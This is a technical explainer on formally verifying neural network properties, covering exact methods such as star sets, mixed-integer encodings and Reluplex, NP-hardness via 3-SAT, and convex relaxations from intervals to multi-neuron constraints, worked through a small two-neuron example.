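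In the running example, the input (1, 0) violates y ≤ 1.5 by 0.5. Changing each coordinate by at most δ changes the output by at most 2δ, so every input in the square with both coordinates less than 0.25 away from (1, 0) is also a counterexample. These inputs form a rectangle covering about 3% of the square. The full set of counterexamples covers about 14%.

The neighbourhood may still be far too small for random testing to find. With 784 inputs, a cube one tenth as wide as X in every direction fills only 10^−784 of X's volume.

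Each of the three conditions matters. Some traffic-sign networks in the competition use a sign function, which jumps between −1 and 1, so they are not continuous. If X fixes an input at one value, the neighbourhood has no width in that direction. An introductory VNN-LIB example by Roy and colleagues fixes every input at 0, so X is a single point and we can decide the property by running the network once.

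If Y leaves out its boundary, a single input can violate the property while all other nearby inputs satisfy it. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark relies on this. Each network encodes a logical formula with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables, each represented by an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The first output is at least 1 if the inputs are all 0 or 1 and make the formula true. The second output is positive whenever any input is strictly between 0 and 1. This can be done with an expression such as x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 but positive in between.

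A counterexample needs a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. Only corners of the input box can qualify, so sampling real numbers at random has zero probability of finding a counterexample. SobolBox avoids this problem by rounding its samples to 0 or 1, and it found counterexamples for 49 of the 50 invalid properties. Four tools correctly decided all 100 problems. Ladner and colleagues could confirm this because the benchmark's author knew the answers in advance.

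### Combining properties

A few rules let us derive new results from old ones, or break a difficult property into easier parts.

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| A valid property stays valid if X shrinks or Y grows | The image can only shrink, and Y still contains it |
| An invalid property stays invalid if X grows or Y shrinks | The same counterexample still works |
| A property is valid on X₁ ∪ X₂ exactly when it is valid on both | f(X₁ ∪ X₂) = f(X₁) ∪ f(X₂) |
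| A property with output region Y₁ ∩ Y₂ is valid exactly when it is valid for both | An output must belong to both regions |
| If f(X) ⊆ Y and g(Y) ⊆ Z, then g(f(X)) ⊆ Z | Every output of f is an input that the second property covers |

The first rule lets a verifier use an input region with a simpler shape than X. Xiang and colleagues cover X with small cubes, some of which may extend beyond its edges. If the property is valid on all the cubes, it is valid on X. But a violation at an input outside X is not a counterexample, because the property covers only inputs in X.

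The rule for unions lets us split the running example's square at x1 = 0. On the left half, y is at most 1, so y ≤ 1.5 is valid there. The property fails at (1, 0) in the right half, so it is invalid on the whole square. In general, a property that is invalid on one part is invalid on the whole, even if the verdicts on the other parts are unknown. To prove the property valid on the whole, a verifier has to prove it on every part.

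The last rule lets us analyse a network one layer at a time, but failing to prove a property this way doesn't make it invalid. In the running example, h1 and h2 are each between 0 and 2. If we keep only those two ranges, the best upper limit we can prove for their sum is 4, so we can't prove y ≤ 3. The limit is 4 because the box of possible values includes the pair (2, 2), which the first layer never produces.

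## How is a property decided exactly, and at what cost?

An exact method correctly decides every property, given enough time and memory. Such methods exist for ReLU networks because the reachable output set consists of finitely many polytopes. One approach computes all the polytopes and compares each with Y. Another searches for a counterexample without building the set. The running time of both can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and complexity theory suggests that every exact method will be slow on some networks.

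### One polytope for each activation pattern

An activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off. Xiang and colleagues write it as a list of ones and zeros and put the list on the diagonal of a matrix P, whose other entries are all 0. If a layer's weighted sums are z = Wx + b, then for inputs with that pattern

h = Pz, where Pz ≥ 0 and (I − P)z ≤ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones along the whole diagonal. Multiplying by P keeps the sums of the neurons that are on and replaces the others with 0. The inequalities require the kept sums to be non-negative and the replaced sums to be non-positive.

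Each of these inequalities is linear in x, so each neuron restricts the inputs to a half-space. If X is a polytope, the inputs in X that share a pattern therefore form a polytope too. The layer is affine on that polytope, so its outputs also form a polytope, and the next layer's weighted sums are again affine functions of x. The same argument applies to every later layer, so f(X) is a union of at most 2^N polytopes for a network with N neurons.

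Xiang and colleagues' displayed formula for patterns with both on and off neurons omits the multiplication by P, although their text and figure include it. Without that multiplication, the quarter of the running example's diamond where z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 would remain a triangle, but the ReLU flattens it onto an edge.

Most of the 2^N patterns usually never occur. Each neuron in the first layer switches between on and off at a flat boundary in the input space, and N flat boundaries cut an n-dimensional space into at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n) parts, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so its first layer can produce at most about 2.4 million of the 2^50 (about 10^15) patterns. Applying the same limit to each layer in turn gives at most about 10^38 patterns for the whole network, out of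 2^300 (about 10^90).

The number can be far smaller still on one input region. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues computed the exact reachable set of one ACAS Xu network for the input box of property 3, and it consisted of 421 polytopes.

### Computing the set with stars

Their method stores each polytope as a star set. A star has a centre c, some basis vectors v1, …, vm, and a list of linear inequalities. It contains every point

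c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm

whose coefficients α1, …, αm satisfy the inequalities. To apply an affine map x → Wx + b, we replace c with Wc + b and each vector v with Wv. The inequalities stay the same because they concern only the coefficients. To cut the star with a half-space, we rewrite the half-space's inequality in terms of the coefficients and add it to the list.

A polytope described by inequalities on the points themselves is harder to map, because we have to work out which inequalities the mapped points satisfy. An earlier method by some of the same researchers used such polytopes, and the star method was more than 70 times faster on average on the ACAS Xu problems in their comparison.

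To apply each neuron's ReLU, the method first finds the lowest and highest values of the neuron's weighted sum on the star by solving two linear programmes. A linear programme minimises or maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and computers can solve it in polynomial time. If the sum is never negative, the star stays as it is. If it is never positive, the method sets the neuron's coordinate to 0 in the centre and in every basis vector. If the sum can have either sign, the neuron is unstable, and the method splits the star into the points where the sum is at least 0 and the points where it is negative. It then sets the neuron's coordinate to 0 in the negative part.

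In the running example, the initial star has its centre at (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between −1 and 1. The coefficients α1 and α2 therefore equal the inputs x1 and x2. The first layer's affine map leaves the centre at (0, 0) and changes the basis vectors to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives the diamond from the first section.

The first neuron's sum, α1 + α2, ranges from −2 to 2, so the star splits. On both halves, the second neuron's sum, α1 − α2, still ranges from −2 to 2, so each half splits again. The output layer then adds the two coordinates.

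| Part of the square | Added inequalities | Basis vectors after the ReLUs | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 0 | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2·α1 | 0 to 2 |
| Top | α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | (1, 0), (1, 0) | α1 + α2 | 0 to 2 |
| Bottom | α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 0 | (0, 1), (0, −1) | α1 − α2 | 0 to 2 |
| Left | α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

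Before the output layer, the four stars are the pieces of the triangle from the first section, and the final outputs again fill [0, 2].

To decide y ≤ 2.5, we add the condition y > 2.5 to each star and check whether any coefficients still satisfy all the inequalities. None do, so the property is valid. To decide y ≤ 1.5, we add y > 1.5 instead. Three of the four stars still contain points, so that property is invalid. On the right star, the added condition becomes α1 > 0.75. Because the coefficients are the inputs, this condition and the star's other inequalities describe every counterexample in that part of the square, and the three stars together give the complete set. Tran and colleagues did the same for an invalid property of the ACAS Xu network with 421 stars. Sixty stars reached the unsafe region, and building the full set of counterexamples took about one second.

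In the worst case, every neuron splits every star, so a network with N neurons produces 2^N stars. Each star can also gain an inequality for every neuron. But the stars don't depend on each other, so many processors can work on them at once.

### Encoding the network as a mixed-integer programme

We may only need the largest output, not the whole set. A mixed-integer linear programme can find it. This is a linear programme in which some variables have to be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe an encoding with one such variable per ReLU. For the running example, with a1 and a2 equal to 1 when their neurons are on, it becomes:

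```
maximise    h1 + h2
subject to  -1 <= x1 <= 1
            -1 <= x2 <= 1
            x1 + x2 = h1 - s1
            x1 - x2 = h2 - s2
            0 <= h1 <= 2*a1      0 <= s1 <= 2*(1 - a1)
            0 <= h2 <= 2*a2      0 <= s2 <= 2*(1 - a2)
            a1, a2 in {0, 1}
```

If a1 = 1, then s1 must be 0, so h1 equals x1 + x2 and cannot be negative. If a1 = 0, then h1 must be 0, so s1 equals −(x1 + x2) and the sum cannot be positive. The four choices of a1 and a2 are the four activation patterns. The largest output is 2 for each pattern with at least one neuron on and 0 when both are off, so the overall maximum is 2. This proves y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2.5 and refutes y ≤ 1.5.

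A solver need not try all four choices. It can first let a1 and a2 take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear programme with a maximum of 3. This proves y ≤ 3 but not y ≤ 2.5, so the solver then fixes a1. With a1 = 0, the maximum is 2 even if a2 can still be a fraction, so one linear programme covers two patterns. With a1 = 1, the maximum is still 3, so the solver must also fix a2, and the maximum is then 2 for either value. Three cases are therefore enough to prove y ≤ 2.5.

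The constant 2 in the constraints comes from the range of the weighted sums, which is −2 to 2. A larger constant gives the same final answer but a looser first bound. With 100 in place of 2, the first linear programme has a maximum of 101. A constant that is too small gives wrong answers. With 0.5, the programme excludes the input (1, 0) and has a maximum of 1, so the solver would wrongly accept the invalid property y ≤ 1.5. The solver therefore needs correct bounds on every weighted sum, and these always exist when the input region is bounded. Tight bounds also reduce the solver's work, because they can show that a neuron is always on or always off, and such a neuron needs no whole-number variable.

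### Reluplex

Another option is to treat verification as a logical question. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for some branch of mathematics, such as linear arithmetic. In a simple encoding, each ReLU satisfies either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. The solver may then have to work through 2^N combinations, and Katz and colleagues observed that this encoding works in practice only for very small networks.

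Their solver, Reluplex, delays these choices for as long as it can. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programmes that keeps a value for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. Simplex repeatedly moves such a variable back within its bounds and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. It stops when every variable is within bounds or when no adjustment can fix one that is out of bounds.

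Reluplex also lets the ReLUs be temporarily wrong. It treats z and h = ReLU(z) as separate variables and repairs any mismatch by changing one of them. For example, we can look for a violation of y ≤ 1.5 in the running example by requiring y ≥ 1.6. One possible sequence of repairs is:

| Step | x1, x2 | z1, z2 | h1, h2 | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | y is below 1.6 |
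| Raise h1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.6, 0 | 1.6 | h1 should be 0 |
| Raise z1 to match, using x1 | 1.6, 0 | 1.6, 1.6 | 1.6, 0 | 1.6 | x1 is above 1, and h2 should be 1.6 |
| Lower x1 to 1 and raise x2 | 1, 0.6 | 1.6, 0.4 | 1.6, 0 | 1.6 | h2 should be 0.4 |
| Lower z2 to match, using x2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1.6, 0 | 1.6 | h1 should be 2 |
| Raise h1 to match | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 | Nothing |

The input (1, 1) gives an output of 2, so it is a counterexample. The search never had to choose in advance whether a neuron was on or off.

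Repairs alone cannot prove that y ≤ 2.5 is valid, because the equations and the separate bounds on h1 and h2 allow y = 4. Reluplex would keep finding new mismatches. It therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on a neuron when its count reaches a limit, which Katz and colleagues set at 5. If the first neuron is off, y = h2, which is at most 2. If it is on, a second split gives two cases, and y is at most 2 in both. These are the same three cases as in the mixed-integer search.

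After a split, Reluplex recalculates the bounds on other variables, which may show that more neurons must be on or must be off. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. When the bounds on a variable contradict each other, the solver identifies which earlier split caused the contradiction, so it can undo several splits at once.

### Early results on ACAS Xu

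Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems that used two of the 300-neuron networks. In each problem, the solver had to find an input that would raise one output to a given value, and such an input always existed. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programmes, solved three within a second or so but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Of the four SMT solvers, two solved two problems each and the other two solved none within the four-hour limit.

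They then tested the ten standard properties.

| Property | Valid | Invalid | Undecided | Hours for decided cases | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 | 372,903 |
| 3 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 548,496 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 116,697 |
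| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Reluplex decided 166 of the 171 cases in about ten days of computing. The times varied greatly even though all the networks are the same size. Property 3, with its tiny input box, took about 11 minutes per network. Property 1 took nearly three hours per decided network, and Reluplex timed out on property 7, which covers almost the whole input space.

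Local robustness tests on one of the networks showed the same effect. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.01, but about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

In 2019, Tran and colleagues compared their exact star method with Reluplex on 17 combinations of network and property, all valid. The star method was about 19 times faster on average, but it used 90 processor cores, while Reluplex did not run in parallel. They give times for different numbers of cores in only one case. In that case, the star method took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten, while Reluplex took 653 seconds. Much of the star method's advantage therefore seems to come from parallel computing.

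The benchmark is now much easier to solve. The three tools with complete results in the 2026 competition settled even property 7. Modern tools still split the problem into cases, but they combine this with fast approximate bounds.

### Why finding a counterexample is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A counterexample here is an input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities and whose output satisfies another.

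A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P equals NP, but the question was still unsolved on 28 November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem*.

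Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern of a counterexample as a short proof that a property is invalid. Once we know the pattern, only a linear programme remains, and we can solve that in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the proof, since we can check it by running the network. Sälzer and Lange point out that an input consists of real numbers, and that this earlier argument doesn't show that any counterexample has a short description. One does exist whenever the property is invalid, because a linear programme with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one of polynomial length.

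To show that the problem is NP-hard, both papers translate 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

in which each bracket, or clause, has three parts. We give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and build the formula from small pieces:

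- "Not A" becomes 1 − A.
- "A or B or C" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C). This is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise.
- "And" becomes a sum over the clauses. With three clauses, the sum is 3 exactly when all of them are true.

If A, B and C are true and D is false, every clause is true and the output is 3. Changing B to false makes the second clause false and reduces the output to 2. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some input made of zeros and ones gives an output of 3.

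The remaining difficulty is to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input, with a very small ε, and required it to be between 0 and ε. They claimed that this holds only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. But at x = 0.5 the expression is 0, which meets the requirement. In fact, Sälzer and Lange show that every x from 0 to 1 meets it, so the condition excludes nothing. They replace it with

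ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0

which is true only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues published a different repair of this part in a later version of their paper. The SAT ReLU benchmark from the previous section uses the same function as Sälzer and Lange, with the opposite sign.

Deciding a property is NP-hard even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange combine the pieces into a network with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network has 2n + m ReLUs. For inputs between 0 and 1, its output never exceeds n/2, and it can reach n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The example formula has four variables and three clauses, so its network needs 11 ReLUs, and the property y < 2 is valid exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Like the tests on the running example, this property consists of a box of inputs and one upper limit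 on the output.

The problem also remains NP-hard when the network's weights and biases are restricted to three values: 0, one positive number and one negative number.

Deciding validity is the opposite problem and therefore co-NP-complete. Nobody knows whether every valid property has a short proof, as every invalid one does.

### Quantised networks

A quantised network uses whole numbers with a fixed number of bits, which saves memory and energy. It has finitely many inputs, so we could in principle decide any property by trying them all. This is rarely practical, and *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* argues that no shortcut works in every case. The 2020 technical report notes that the 3-SAT translation works for quantised networks too, so verifying them is also NP-hard.

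The problem becomes PSPACE-hard if the property can use a logic that compares and combines individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is probably larger, though nobody has proved it. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), deciding whether a formula of bitwise operations can be true is only NP-complete on its own, even when a short description specifies very long strings of bits. The extra difficulty appears to come from combining such formulas with a network's arithmetic.

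### Sigmoid networks and an open question about real numbers

A property of a ReLU network is always decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, because there are finitely many activation patterns to check. This argument doesn't apply to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which has no linear pieces.

For a sigmoid network, the existence of a counterexample is still a statement about real numbers. We can write each neuron's equation s = σ(z) as s·(1 + e^(−z)) = 1, so the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. An algorithm that decides every such statement would therefore decide every property that sets linear conditions on a sigmoid network's inputs and outputs. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether such an algorithm exists, and *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the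 Exponential Function Problem* (2023) connects his question to neural network verification.

Such an algorithm exists for the case without exponentials, but whether one exists with them was still unknown in 2026. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that it does if Schanuel's conjecture is true, which is an unproved claim about how exponentials of numbers can be related algebraically. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new route to their result. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still describes decidability as a conjecture.

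The open question matters little for most practical properties. Suppose the input region is a box and the output region includes its boundary. Dividing the box into small enough cells will eventually prove any property that is valid with a positive minimum margin. If a property is invalid, a fine enough grid will eventually find a counterexample, because the counterexamples fill a positive volume. Both searches might continue forever only when the minimum margin is exactly 0. According to a result cited in the 2023 paper, the problem is NP-complete for both smooth and piecewise-linear activations if we accept a small error ε in the computed maximum and minimum outputs.

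### What this means for trained networks

NP-hardness means that no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on all ReLU networks unless P = NP, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. The networks in the hardness proof encode logical formulas. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce similar networks, although no theorem rules it out. Even networks that encode formulas can be practical to verify at moderate sizes, as the 2026 results on the SAT ReLU benchmark show.

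The number of unstable neurons, meaning ReLUs that are on for some inputs in the region and off for others, is often a better guide to difficulty than the total number of neurons. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is held below a fixed limit, however many purely affine neurons the network has. A ReLU that stays on or stays off throughout the input region acts as an affine neuron. Each unstable neuron can double the number of linear programmes to solve, so ten require at most 1,024 and 40 could require about a trillion.

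A smaller input region usually has fewer unstable neurons. In the running example, if x1 is between 0.8 and 1 and x2 is between −0.2 and 0.2, both weighted sums are at least 0.6. Both neurons are then always on, so y equals 2·x1 and the reachable set, [1.6, 2], can be computed without splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, Reluplex's maximum depth of nested splits averaged only 21 to 69, depending on the property and verdict.

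Other trained networks are much harder to verify. Tran and colleagues also tried their exact method on networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 784 inputs instead of five. On a network with 140 neurons, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network, the method proved robustness to changes of up to 0.0058 in each pixel but ran out of memory on larger changes. On four larger networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it timed out after one hour.

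These hardness results apply to methods that must decide every property. A verifier that may answer "unknown" can run in polynomial time on every network, but unless P = NP, it will leave some properties undecided.

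## How can an approximate output set prove a property?

An over-approximation of f(X) proves a property if it lies inside Y. A verifier can compute an over-approximation quickly by working through the network layer by layer. Starting with the input region, it finds a simple shape for each layer that contains everything the layer can output on the previous shape. No step leaves out a reachable value, so the last shape contains all of f(X). But each step may add values that no input produces, and the verifier carries these into later layers. Researchers call this build-up of error the wrapping effect.

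The main source of error is unstable neurons, whose weighted sum z lies between bounds l and u with l < 0 < u. For each one, the method replaces h = ReLU(z) with looser constraints, called a relaxation. The four most common relaxations are below, where λ = u/(u − l). In the running example, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 1/2.

| Method | Constraints on an unstable neuron | Bounds on y in the running example |
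|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 ≤ h ≤ u | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotopes | λz ≤ h ≤ λ(z − l) | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds | αz ≤ h ≤ λ(z − l), for some α from 0 to 1 | 0 to 3, with α = 0 |
| Triangle | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ λ(z − l) | 0 to 3 |

The true range is 0 to 2.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. If a layer's inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, its weighted sums have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The ReLU then turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

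In the running example, the inputs have midpoint 0 and half-width 1, so both weighted sums have half-width 2. The upper limit is again 4, as in the earlier layer-by-layer analysis, which proves none of the three test properties. The intervals do not record that the two neurons share their inputs.

The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis gave each neuron an interval and narrowed it by passing constraints forwards and backwards through the network. Thrun used it to check if-then rules about what a trained network does.

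### Zonotopes

A zonotope does record shared inputs. It is the set of all points

c + e1·g1 + … + em·gm

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors, and each coefficient e ranges from −1 to 1 independently of the others. In other words, it is a star whose coefficients have no constraints beyond these ranges. Neurons that depend on the same input share a coefficient, and an affine map combines their dependence exactly.

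For an unstable neuron, the relaxation allows any h between two parallel lines, λz and λ(z − l). We can write this as the line halfway between them plus a new coefficient for the uncertainty. In the running example:

h1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2 + e1/2

h2 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2 + e2/2

y = x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2

The terms in x2 cancel, which they could not do with intervals, so y lies between −1 and 3, which proves y ≤ 3. But the lower bound is worse than the one from intervals, because the lower line allows h = −1 at z = −2, even though a ReLU is never negative. Keeping the better bound from the two methods on each side gives 0 to 3.

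### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation lets the two lines that bound the ReLU have different slopes. The upper line, λ(z − l), joins the ReLU's values at z = l and z = u. The lower line can be αz for any α from 0 to 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

The best-known versions are CROWN and DeepPoly, which Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe as mathematically identical. To find an upper bound on an output, they work backwards:

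1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Substitute the formula for each z in terms of the previous layer, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain, then set each input to the end of its range that gives the larger value.

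In the running example, h ≤ (z + 2)/2 for both neurons, so

y ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 + (z2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

This proves y ≤ 3 but not y ≤ 2.5. At (1, 0), the true output is 2. Each neuron outputs 1 there, but its upper line gives 1.5.

In a deeper network, each neuron's lines depend on its l and u. The method therefore runs the same backward pass for every neuron, one layer at a time, before it reaches the output.

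### Optimising the lower slope

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some give tighter bounds than others. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that several published methods differ only in their choice of α. Setting α = λ makes the lines parallel, as in a zonotope. CROWN sets α for each neuron based on that neuron's bounds, and DeepPoly typically uses 0 or 1.

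A slope in between can prove something that neither extreme can. Consider the requirement y ≥ x1 in the running example, which is valid. If the lower lines have slopes α1 and α2, then

y − x1 ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the square is −|α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|. This is −1 when each slope is either 0 or 1, and −0.4 when both slopes are 0.3. When both are 0.5, it is 0, which proves the requirement.

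α-CROWN, part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It repeatedly calculates how a small change in each slope would affect the bound and adjusts the slopes in the direction that improves it. It can stop at any time, since every intermediate answer is also a valid bound.

This doesn't help prove y ≤ 2.5 in the running example. Both neurons have positive weights in y, so the upper bound uses only their upper lines, which have no free slope.

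### The triangle and its barrier

The triangle relaxation keeps both lower constraints, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, together with the upper line. These constraints form a triangle in the (z, h) plane, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. We can then maximise or minimise the output with a linear programme that includes all the neurons at once. The two lower constraints imply h ≥ αz, so no choice of slopes gives tighter output bounds than this linear programme when both use the same l and u for each neuron.

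The linear programme still gives a maximum of 3 for the running example. At the input (1, 0), both weighted sums are 1, and the triangle allows h1 = h2 = 1.5. The mixed-integer solver in the previous section found the same maximum before it fixed any neuron as on or off.

No method that relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the range of its weighted sum, can give a tighter bound than the triangle. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Another method leaves the original problem unrelaxed and solves its Lagrangian dual, a related optimisation problem whose answer is always a valid bound. They proved that this method gives exactly the same bound as the best separate relaxation.

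They then measured how much the barrier matters in practice by solving the linear programmes for every neuron, and then for the output, in each of several networks. This took more than 22 years of processor time in total. The results below are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained on MNIST digits. The percentages are bounds on the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some change of at most ε per pixel.

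| Training | ε | Lower bound from an attack | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Upper bound from the triangle | Upper bound from faster linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To have tight linear bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the ordinary network, the exact solver proved that at most 13.5% of the test images are vulnerable, but the triangle relaxation could not rule out an error on 26.4%. So on at least 12.9% of the test images, the network is robust but the triangle relaxation cannot prove it. This gap nearly disappears for the network in the last row, whose training took the relaxation into account.

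A large upper bound may mean that the relaxation is loose or that the network really behaves badly. Comparing the bound with the result of an attack helps to tell which. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) makes this comparison for sparse autoencoders, networks used to translate a language model's internal values into features people can understand. An autoencoder should reproduce the original values closely, so the property is that the error in every coordinate stays between −δ and δ. For the language model GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff used reachable sets to find the smallest δ they could prove and attacks to find the largest error they could produce. Both numbers rise in later layers, so the autoencoders really are less accurate there. These proofs cover one layer at a time because the verifiers can't yet carry a set of inputs through the whole model.

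### Constraints on several neurons

The triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1.5 because each one ignores the other neuron. In *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, Singh and colleagues relax several ReLUs together. For the two neurons in the running example, they obtain the additional constraint

2·h1 + 2·h2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2

We can check this on the diamond of possible pairs (z1, z2). On each quarter of the diamond, the left-hand side is linear, so its largest value is at a corner. It equals 2 at all four tips of the diamond and 0 at the centre, so the constraint holds everywhere. It excludes the false point, where the left-hand side is 4. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, we get

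y ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2

This proves y ≤ 2.5, and the bound is exact.

The improvement depends on knowing that (z1, z2) lies in the diamond. If we knew only that each weighted sum is between −2 and 2, we would have to allow z1 = z2 = 2, where the left-hand side is 4. Relaxing the two neurons together would then be no better than using two triangles. Singh and colleagues' method, k-ReLU, therefore first bounds sums and differences of the weighted sums in each group. A group of k neurons gets 3^k − 1 such bounds, or 8 for a pair and 26 for a group of three.

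In a test on an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons each, using pairs instead of separate triangles made the volume of the output box about 9 million times smaller, and using groups of three made it about 1.5 billion times smaller. The network has ten outputs, so each output's range shrank on average by a factor of about 5 with pairs and 8 with groups of three.

Another option is to consider one neuron together with its inputs. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derive the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU whose inputs range over a box. In the running example, it includes the constraints

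h1 ≤ 1 + x2

h2 ≤ 1 − x2

The first inequality, h1 ≤ 1 + x2, holds because x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2, and 1 + x2 is never negative. The second holds for the same reason with the sign of x2 reversed. Adding them gives y ≤ 2. The relaxation also includes h1 ≤ 1 + x1. The triangle's upper line for h1 is the average of this bound and h1 ≤ 1 + x2, and that average is too weak to prove y ≤ 2.

The number of these constraints can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron. But Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' method finds the most violated one in linear time, so a solver can add constraints only as needed. They also built a faster version that passes linear bounds backwards, as DeepPoly does. In their experiments, this version proved robustness for more images than the linear programme with a triangle for every neuron.

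Joint constraints take a lot of computation to find exactly, because a group of k ReLUs has up to 2^k on-off patterns and the method needs the smallest convex set that contains them all. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, approximate this set in polynomial time, which lets them use many overlapping groups of three to five neurons. They proved robustness for more images than earlier methods did: up to 14% more on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks, and up to 34% more on networks with tanh, another S-shaped function. *PRIMA* also verified a driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes. The amount of computation is still a concern, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing joint constraints for only a small, selected set of neurons and treating the rest separately.

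### Which functions can a relaxation bound exactly?

Different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may give exact bounds for one but not another. Baader and colleagues ask which functions can be computed by at least one ReLU network for which a given relaxation gives exact bounds on every input box.

The relaxation determines which functions of one variable we can handle. Intervals are enough for any piecewise linear function that only rises or only falls, but they can't handle |x|, however we build the network. Linear bounds and triangles can also handle convex functions such as |x|, and joint constraints can handle every continuous piecewise linear function.

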